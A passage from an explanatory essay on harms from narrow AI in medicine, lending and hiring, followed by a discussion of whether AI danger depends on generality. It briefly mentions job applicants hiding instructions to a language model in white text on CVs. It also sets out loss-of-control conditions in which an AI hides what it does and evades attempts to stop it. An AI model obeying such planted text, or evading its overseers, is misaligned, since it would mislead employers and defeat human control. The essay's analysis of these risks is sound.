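These figures also suggest that most of the extra cancers were not about to cause symptoms. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. The others would presumably have been found later, or never. The expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is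 reasonable, but the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

AI also raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by 8.1 percentage points in an analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues. However, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports that doctors using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Nobody yet knows whether AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents deaths from cancer.

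If the Polish result is right, some of these trials may also exaggerate the benefit of AI. In trials where the same doctors examine patients both with and without AI, getting used to it could make them worse at examining patients without it. The AI would then look better even if it had not helped them find more adenomas.

### Recalls and missing trials

Most AI medical devices in the US reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not have to test it prospectively on patients.

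Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been recalled. Some were recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recalls, of which 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

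A later analysis makes the link between recalls and a lack of clinical testing look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, including 2.6% of those with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. But after adjusting for other features, they estimated that a typical device's risk of recall in its first year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the margins of error overlapped heavily.

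Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware, so some recalls may have had little to do with AI. The most common reported problem was how people used the devices.

Recalls are also a poor way to find some of the harms in this section. The program that predicted cost worked as designed, so there was no malfunction to report.

Clinical trials would be more informative, but they seem to be rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

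The true numbers are probably higher. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, and they list none identified as taking place in a single country outside the US. They therefore seem to have missed MASAI, although the FDA has cleared the software used in that trial. But even if they missed nine out of ten trials, three-quarters of the devices would still have no trial.

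### Which harms better accuracy would remove

A more accurate sepsis alarm would miss fewer patients and raise fewer false alerts. If the system in the worked example flagged 1% of healthy patients instead of 10%, it would raise 98 false alerts alongside the 160 true ones, and 62% of its alerts would be right. The hospital would still have to check that the system was this accurate for its own patients and that its alerts came early enough, because an accurate alert is little use if the doctor has already started treatment.

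Better accuracy would not have helped the patients whom the cost program passed over, because a program that predicted cost perfectly would still rank a very sick person who gets little care below a healthier person who gets a lot. To fix that, the developer has to change what the program predicts.

Over-reliance could get worse as a system improves. Suppose a program is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors catch half of its errors, so 5% of patients get a wrong result. A better program is wrong in only 2% of cases, but doctors have come to trust it and catch only a tenth of its errors, so 1.8% of patients get a wrong result. Patients are much safer overall with the better program, but doctors are far less likely to notice its mistakes, and if it breaks down, doctors who are out of practice will have to manage without it.

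## Harm from narrow AI in banking and hiring

Banks and employers use software to select people, and the companies that make and use it see outcomes only for the people selected. A bank never finds out that someone it refused a loan would have repaid it, and an employer never finds out that it turned away the best candidate for a job. A hospital, by contrast, usually finds out when its sepsis alarm has missed someone, because the patient gets worse on the ward.

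### Mistakes that leave no trace

Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains, a lender observes repayment or default only if it makes the loan, and an employer observes job performance only after hiring someone. An imaginary bank with 1,000 applicants shows where the information goes missing:

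1. The bank's model approves 600 people and refuses 400.
2. Of the 600, 570 repay and 30 default. The bank knows about every default.
3. Of the 400, suppose 280 would have repaid. They never got the money, so the bank has no record of this.
4. The bank checks its approvals and finds that 95% were right. Across all 1,000 applicants, only 690 decisions were right: 570 good loans and 120 refusals that avoided a default.
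5. The bank trains its next model on the 600. Nothing in the data suggests that it should treat people like the 280 differently.

Each default also gives the bank a reason to tighten its rules. But the bank never finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so their cases give it no reason to relax those rules.

Testing the model on past loans doesn't solve the problem, because refused applicants are missing from the test too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit models on approved applicants gave systematically wrong estimates of their accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. The bank also can't assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same details on file, because a loan officer may have noticed something that wasn't recorded. *Identification and Inference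 for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) tries to allow for this.

A bank could approve a few refused applicants at random to see whether they repay, though it would lose money on some of them. Researchers have a cheaper method for cases where several people make the decisions. If two loan officers see similar applicants and one is more lenient, the lenient officer's extra loans show whether people the stricter officer would have refused repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on this idea. The method can't reveal anything about people whom every officer refuses.

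### Thin credit records

Lenders say that people with few past loans or a short borrowing history have thin credit files. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied how thin files affect US mortgage applicants, using a panel of credit reports on 50 million people. They couldn't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid the mortgage, so they checked whether those applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

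VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default less well for minority and low-income applicants. Its AUC, the measure used earlier for the sepsis alarm, was 7% to 9% lower for these groups. Their scores were noisier, meaning that they overstated some applicants' risk and understated others' by larger amounts.

Noise can cost a good borrower a loan even if the lender has no prejudice. A sensible lender gives less weight to a noisy score and relies more on the average for similar applicants. If true creditworthiness and noise both follow bell curves, and we measure scores from the average, the calculation is:

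lender's estimate = score × V / (V + N)

Here V is the variance (the squared spread) of true creditworthiness and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose the spread of true creditworthiness is 1 and the spread of the noise is 0.5 for most applicants. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the spread of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, which would make it 1.1. Two people each score 2 points above average:

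- less noise: 2 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6
- more noise: 2 × 1 / (1 + 1.21) ≈ 0.9

If the lender approves anyone above 1, only the first person gets a mortgage, although their scores are identical. The same calculation helps people with bad scores, because the lender discounts those scores too.

Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and tried machine learning with hundreds of details from credit reports, but neither reduced the gap between groups much. About half of the gap came from what was in the files, such as how many loans people had and how long their histories were. The lender therefore needs different data, perhaps records of rent payments, more than it needs a better model.

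Blattner and Nelson estimated that making the scores equally precise would remove up to half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would come from correcting refusals that made no economic sense. These figures are rough because they come from a simulation that holds the rest of the mortgage market fixed. It also leaves out a longer-term effect that could make matters worse. Someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one, so their credit file can stay thin for years.

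### Who pays more for the same loan

Comparing approval rates or interest rates between groups is easy, but the groups may differ in income, debt and savings. Adjusting for credit scores helps less than it seems to because the scores are less reliable for some groups.

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) makes a neater comparison. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy many US mortgages and cover the lender's losses if borrowers default. In return they charge a fee, set by a table based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the table pose the same credit risk to the lender, almost none, so if one pays a higher interest rate, the risk of default can't be the reason.

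Black and Latino borrowers did pay more on these loans and others insured by a federal agency, and the difference cost them over $450 million a year. An earlier draft of the paper put the interest rate gap at about 0.08 percentage points on loans to buy a home, or roughly $240 a year on a $300,000 mortgage.

The same draft found that online "fintech" lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, had gaps about 40% smaller than those of conventional lenders. That figure is still often cited, but in the published version, fintech lenders had similar gaps on the loans they sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller ones only on federally insured loans. One possible reason for the gaps is that lenders charge more to people who are less likely to shop around. An algorithm could learn to do this without data on race.

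Bhutta and Hizmo dispute whether minority borrowers pay more overall. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee (discount points) to get a lower interest rate. In federally insured loans, Bhutta and Hizmo found that differences in these fees offset the differences in rates. So the gap in rates seems real, but it may overstate the gap in total cost.

### Accounts frozen by mistake

Banks also use narrow AI to spot fraud. As with sepsis alarms, most alerts can be false because fraud is rare. If 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent, and a system catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one honest payment in 200, about 85% of its alerts will be false.

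A wrongly declined card payment is a nuisance, and a wrongly frozen account can cause a customer to miss a rent payment. Unlike a wrongly refused borrower, the customer knows that the bank has made a mistake and can complain, so the bank can learn from the mistake if someone deals with the complaint.

In 2022 two US regulators fined Bank of America a total of $225 million over its handling of unemployment benefits during the pandemic. One of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found that the bank had replaced proper investigations with an automatic filter that froze people's accounts based on a few simple flags. It also found that the bank had then made it hard for these people to get their money back. The filter was far cruder than modern machine learning. A better one would have frozen fewer accounts by mistake, but the people whose accounts it did wrongly freeze would still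 have needed to reach someone at the bank for help.

Banks often refuse to explain why they have frozen an account, partly because it can be a crime to tell customers that the bank has reported them for suspected money laundering.

### The reasons a borrower is owed

People who are refused a loan have a stronger right to an explanation. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles them to the specific main reasons, and under the CFPB's Regulation B the lender can't just say that they failed to reach the required score. Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* describes CFPB guidance that holds lenders responsible for the notices giving these reasons, even when another company provides the model.

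A lender that uses a simple points system can read off the reasons for a refusal. If it uses a model that combines hundreds of inputs, it has to run a second calculation to estimate which inputs lowered the score most, and different methods can give different answers. Even a correct reason may not show that the refusal was a mistake. "Too few credit accounts" may be why the model gave someone a low score, yet that person might have repaid the loan in full.

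The EU's Court of Justice has gone further in some respects. In 2023 it ruled that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough.

### What US regulators found, and what they stopped looking for

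In January 2025 the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reported on examinations of unnamed lenders that use credit scoring models, some built with machine learning. According to Orrick (2025), Black and Hispanic applicants for credit cards had worse outcomes than White applicants, and the CFPB suggested that the way lenders built or used their models may have contributed. The gaps affected both approvals and prices. Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month* notes that the lenders' systems for checking legal compliance were deficient.

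The CFPB's findings had relied on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful if it looks neutral but harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. Later that year, the agency announced in its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and would concentrate on intentional discrimination.

In April 2026 the CFPB finalized a rule, in force from 21 July, that removes tests based on effects from Regulation B (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never allowed such tests. Consumer lawyers reply that courts, Congress and regulators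 had accepted them for about 50 years (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, 2026). A former CFPB official told Bloomberg Government that courts may well reject the rule.

Whoever is right about the statute, the change matters especially for software because a scoring model has no intentions. A regulator that looks only for intentional discrimination has to find a person who meant to discriminate, but the gaps found in January 2025 could continue without any such person.

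Disparate impact remains part of the Fair Housing Act, so it still applies to most home loans. The CFPB's final rule is likely to have the largest effects on credit cards, car finance and personal loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that state laws are unaffected. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college.

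### Hiring tools that copy past hiring

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the standard example of software that learns an employer's past hiring patterns. Reuters reported in 2018 that a team at Amazon began building it in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 they had noticed that it did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on men's CVs, such as "executed".

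The engineers made the tool ignore the words they had found, but they could not be sure it wouldn't find others. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is therefore good evidence of how such a tool goes wrong, but not of how many people it harmed. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann also describes a tool that marked down the word "women's".

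Bias in hiring tools is hard to correct because a company has performance records only for the people it hired, a problem known as selective labels. If it hired few women, even a tool trained on job performance instead of past hiring decisions would have little data on how well women do the job.

### The four-fifths test

Employers can check for unequal treatment without knowing who would have done the job well. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that compares the share of applicants selected from each group. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, they generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact". Suppose a screening tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women:

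0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

The ratio is below 0.80, so the tool fails. To pass, it would have to select at least 24% of women.

The ratio can mislead when few people apply. With 100 men and 100 women, 30 men and 21 women would get through at these rates, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. With 1,000 of each, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

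The test is also much easier to pass when a tool selects most people. If it selects 90% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.89, which passes, yet the tool rejects women at twice the rate of men. Because the test ignores qualifications, a tool can fail it without being unfair or pass it without choosing the right people.

### What New York City's audits found

Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited every year for differences by sex and race. Employers must publish the ratios used to compare groups, but the law sets no minimum ratio. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none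 from comparisons by sex alone.

*Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, had a more reassuring result: it found 13 audits with 386 ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% figure because the audits had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of audits would contain at least one ratio that low. Some low ratios will be chance results in small groups, so the 53% figure does not mean that half of the tools discriminate.

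Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the ratios leave those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose 40 of 100 women get through, compared with 50% of men, so the ratio is 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women who got through, the ratio would be 1.2.

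On that extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but both show that a published passing ratio may be unreliable.

Some audits reveal even less about real applicants. The law lets employers use data pooled from other companies, so an employer's audit may contain little or no data on its own applicants. The law also allows test data when there are too few real records, and at least one auditor used scores from a random number generator.

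Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides other conclusions. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a company that uses AI to analyse candidates' voices and body language would not need an audit if it gave equal weight to a few other factors. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

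DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of the law ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 in the same material. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

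### One screen for many employers

An audit of one employer cannot show what happens to a person who applies to many. Suppose a good candidate applies for ten jobs, and each employer's screen has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the ten screens make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the candidate is:

0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006, or about 6 in a million

If all ten employers use the same screen with the same settings, a good candidate has a 30% chance of being rejected by all of them. As with the hospitals that shared one model, the average number of errors is the same whether or not the employers share a screen, so no single employer would notice a difference.

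Real employers fall between these extremes. Human recruiters share prejudices, so their mistakes were never independent, and employers that buy the same software can set it up differently. But even partial sharing has a large effect. If five of the ten employers use one screen and the other five each have their own, the chance of rejection by all ten is 0.3^6, or about 7 in 10,000. That is still small, but it is more than 100 times the chance with ten separate screens.

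Better accuracy does not necessarily make up for this. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, they can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement.

Employers that share a screening system also lose evidence of mistaken rejections. When one employer rejects an applicant and another hires them, the applicant's good performance can show that the rejection was a mistake, but no such evidence appears if every employer rejects the same person.

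### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main legal test of a hiring tool used by many employers is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software handles job applications for more than 11,500 organisations. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that over 356 million applications went through the software in 2024. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through Workday and being rejected every time, sometimes within hours.

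A long run of rejections does not prove discrimination. Someone with a 2% chance at each job would have about a 13% chance of getting 100 rejections from 100 applications. The speed of some replies suggests that software played a part, but the software may have applied a simple rule set by the employer, such as requiring a licence.

In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let Mobley sue Workday as an agent of the employers, because Workday's tools allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains that Lin distinguished this from an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. The company that makes the spreadsheet would not be responsible, because its product takes no part in the decision.

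In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advertisement and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone and that employers use its features in different ways. Lin replied that all the applicants shared the question of whether the system disadvantages older people, however much weight each employer gives to the results.

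In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California, and also allowed a claim that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave (Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

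On 10 November Workday asked the judge to refuse those classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- For most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.
- The three disputed features came from two different companies, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up.
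- The plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The third argument would be strong if rejection rates were about the same in both groups, but similar stories from each group don't show this, because both kinds of employer reject most applicants. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. So far no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

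The evidence that could settle whether Workday's software discriminates by age is hard to get. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers. The plaintiffs also cannot get Workday's own bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, because Workday's lawyers used them to give legal advice. The data the plaintiffs did obtain do not include applicants' ages, and their expert has not analysed age. New York's audits would not have helped, because they cover only race and sex.

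### Language models that read CVs

Employers can now give CVs to a general-purpose language model instead of a purpose-built scoring tool. The task is as narrow as before, however one classifies the model. Researchers have tested such models by changing only the name on a CV, as economists have long done with human recruiters, and have found mixed results.

| Experiment | What the researchers tested | Result |
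|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan (2024) | Three models that rank CVs by their similarity to a job description; over 500 CVs | White-associated names favoured in 85% of comparisons, female names in 11% |
| An, Huang and colleagues (2025) | Five chatbot models scoring about 361,000 invented CVs | Women scored higher and Black men lower; differences of 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired |
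| Karvonen and Marks (2025) | Chatbot models given realistic details about the employer | Black and female candidates favoured, by up to 12 percentage points |

The 85% in the first row measures how consistently the models favoured White names across statistical tests, each covering many CVs. It doesn't measure how much better a White applicant's chances were. All three experiments used models that companies have since replaced.

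The third experiment is the most worrying for anyone who relies on an audit. The models showed little bias when given simple instructions, but bias appeared when Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer would include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably remove the bias. An employer could therefore pass an audit, later reword its instructions and unknowingly introduce a different bias.

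Most of the harms of older hiring tools carry over to language models. The employer still learns nothing about the people it rejects, and recruiters still tend to follow the software's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates using deliberately biased recommendations. When the bias was severe, people followed the recommendations up to about 90% of the time. One harm may be smaller, because an off-the-shelf language model was not trained on the employer's past hiring. It won't reproduce that employer's biases as Amazon's tool did, though it may reproduce others from its training text.

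Language models create new problems in hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that they favour CVs they have written. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in a CV, for instance in white text on a white background, which would not affect a formula that counts years of experience.

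Language models could also make different employers more likely to reject the same applicants. Two rival hiring products may run on the same model without the employers or applicants knowing.

### Compared with the people they replace

Human recruiters and loan officers are biased too. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented job applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively White names. An and colleagues found gaps of about the same size in language models, although the two studies measured different things.

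Some algorithms have done better than people. In a field experiment at a technology company, Cowgill compared candidates chosen by a machine learning model with those chosen by human screeners. The model's choices were 14% more likely to pass a face-to-face interview and get an offer, and the model gave more chances to people with unusual backgrounds. The interviewers did not know who had chosen each candidate, so they could not have favoured the model's choices.

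*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) suggests that the design of the algorithm matters more than whether a company uses one. Li, Raymond and Bergman used records of applicants for professional jobs at a large US company to compare two kinds of algorithm with the company's own recruiters. Both algorithms chose candidates who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. The conventional algorithm, which picked people who resembled past successes, selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. The other gave extra credit to applicants about whom the company knew little, because the company would learn from interviewing them, and it selected a more diverse group than the recruiters did.

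The second algorithm addresses the problem of selective labels by treating missing information as a reason to interview someone. The comparison has the same problem, though, because the researchers could see interview results only for people the company had interviewed, so they had to estimate how the others would have done.

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues found similar evidence at a British lender that assigned applicants to loan officers more or less at random, which let them estimate how loans to people at the margin of approval would turn out. The officers were biased against immigrants and older applicants, apparently because the company rewarded them for short-term results instead of long-term profit. The researchers calculated that a model trained to predict long-term profit would have removed the bias and earned the lender more. A model trained on the officers' own targets might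 well have copied the bias.

Software is also easier to test than a person. An investigator can run the same CV through a model 1,000 times with different names, while a recruiter who kept receiving the same CV would soon become suspicious. But testing a model this way requires access to it and its settings, which a rejected applicant usually doesn't have.

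## Does danger depend on generality?

The narrow systems in hospitals, banks and hiring mostly harm people one at a time. Many people who worry about AI killing thousands or millions at once expect that danger to come from much broader systems. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The gravest harm needs broad ability. A system that does only one thing cannot make a plan, gather resources and get around the people trying to stop it.
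2. Narrow systems lack broad ability.
3. So narrow AI poses only a limited risk.

The second premise is true by definition. The conclusion would be too strong even if the first premise were true, because a system that could never threaten humanity might still kill thousands of people, and few would call that limited. The first premise is harder to judge, and cases from finance, war and biology count against it.

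### Markets and weapons

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the fall partly to an investment fund's selling program in a joint report that year. The fund wanted to sell 75,000 share-index contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

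Other firms' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised trading volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the fund's program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If reselling pushed the volume to 30,000, the program would aim to sell 2,700, even if no new buyers had arrived.

The selling program was far simpler than a chess engine, and most people wouldn't call it AI. How much it contributed to the crash is disputed, and US prosecutors later blamed part of the fall on a London trader's fake orders. The market recovered the same day. So the crash shows that narrow programs can disrupt a huge system by acting quickly and affecting each other, but not that they can cause a catastrophe.

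The Soviet early-warning network was a narrow military system whose only job was to detect missile launches. In September 1983 it mistook sunlight on high clouds for launches and reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. The network was dangerous because its output could have led people to launch nuclear weapons.

Modern targeting software that only scores people may already have contributed to deaths on a large scale. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told Abraham that about 10% of its results were wrong, which would mean it wrongly marked as many as 3,700 people. They also said they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving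 a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts check information.

### Specialised models in biology and chemistry

Scientists use specialised AI tools to predict how molecules behave and to design new ones, but the same abilities can help someone who wants to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing biological tools. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone could download and change them. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

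"Misuse potential" reflects how capable and accessible a tool is, not how much harm it has caused. Many AI-generated designs do not work, so someone still has to test them in a laboratory. An attacker would also need equipment, restricted materials and practical skill. Researchers cannot easily find out how much difference the tools make, because a realistic experiment might break national security laws or weapons treaties. The evidence supports treating some narrow models as potentially very dangerous, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely a disaster is.

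### Where breadth does matter

Some of these biological models, like AlphaFold 3, are not clearly narrow, and someone could use that to defend the first premise. But Bengio and colleagues report similar risks from narrower tools, including one built to make molecules less toxic, which researchers repurposed to do the opposite. And a model that is broad only within biology still can't make plans or gather resources, the abilities behind the claim that grave harm requires breadth.

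A better reply is that a narrow tool needs people to supply what it lacks. A molecule-design tool, for example, has no goals and cannot order supplies. This is true, but it undermines the conclusion that narrow AI poses only a limited risk. If a tool lets someone do something terrible that they could not do alone, it adds a serious risk.

General-purpose AI can make specialised tools more dangerous by letting more people use them. Suppose 500 people have the skill to misuse a certain tool, and one person in 10,000 would want to. The expected number of dangerous users is 0.05. If a chatbot lets 50,000 people operate the same tool, the expected number rises to 5, although the tool hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but developers are adding chat interfaces to biological design software, and AI agents can now operate some specialised tools. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better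 than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Bengio and colleagues note that there is little research on how much such help raises the overall risk, and that experts disagree about whether it matters more for beginners or for people who already have the skills.

The first premise is much stronger for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for this:

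- The system has the necessary abilities, such as hiding what it does, making long-term plans and evading attempts to stop it.
- It tends to use those abilities in harmful ways.
- People deploy it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do so.

A protein model or a credit-scoring system doesn't meet the first condition. A system that could outwit its operators for months would need a range of skills, probably including programming, planning and predicting what people will do.

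Even here, breadth is only part of the explanation. In 1988, a graduate student released a computer worm that could do little except copy itself, yet it spread to thousands of machines and was soon beyond the student's control. People stopped it within days because it couldn't adapt to what they did. A worm needs autonomy to spread, but it would need much more ability to withstand continued efforts to remove it.

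Narrow AI might also contribute indirectly to an existential risk (a threat of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems' social and political effects could make other existential risks worse. For instance, software that spread false reports during a nuclear crisis could make war more likely without being an AGI. The paper proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it supports further research more than any particular level of alarm.

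### Aguirre's three properties

If generality is only part of the danger, a rule based on generality alone will miss some dangerous systems and burden some harmless ones. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a rule based on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the most acute risks come from systems high in all three, and that governments should prevent companies from building them.

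Until regulation is ready, Aguirre would use liability, meaning the duty to pay for harm:

| System | What it lacks | Proposed liability |
|---|---|---|
| A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | High intelligence | Lower |
| A self-driving car | Generality | Existing regulation, with nothing added |
| A very capable general system that mostly just answers questions | Autonomy | Ordinary, based on fault |
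| Full AGI | Nothing | Strict and shared among everyone responsible, with criminal liability for individuals in some cases |

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Aguirre expects this to discourage companies from building AGI until they can make it safe. The proposal also includes hard limits on computation, starting at 10^27 FLOP for training. Aguirre acknowledges that such limits could become outdated. In image recognition, for example, the computation needed for the same performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need only 10^26 in two and a half years.

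The three properties fit loss of control well but the biological cases badly. A molecule-design model is narrow and has no autonomy, so it would qualify for lenient treatment. Aguirre says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules "even if narrow and passive". That exception seems right, and it means the rule needs a second test, based on what a system could help people do.

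Another footnote describes a problem with treating systems more leniently when they lack autonomy. Pushing one of the three properties very far tends to raise the others, and a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous, as when developers build an agent from a chatbot's model. Whether a system gets lenient treatment would therefore have to depend on both how the company sells it and what others can easily build from its model.

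Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead of AGI. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the web version of a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, defines Tool AI as a combination of narrow AI, general-purpose AI at about the human level, and guaranteed human control, so the term doesn't just mean narrow AI. Its examples include coding assistants and research tools. As in other safety-critical fields, a guarantee would consist of a stated failure rate and a good reason to believe it. Aguirre also hopes for mathematical proofs of properties such as "a person can shut this down", though in 2025 engineers could prove such things only for fairly short programs.

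Tool AI would still carry risks, including fraud, job losses and manipulation. Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but not in the same way as a pet tiger.

### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, questions whether very advanced AI has to be one broad agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a model in which many systems each do a limited job and some of them develop new services. Together, the systems could do everything people want from an AGI, though no single system would pursue long-term goals of its own.

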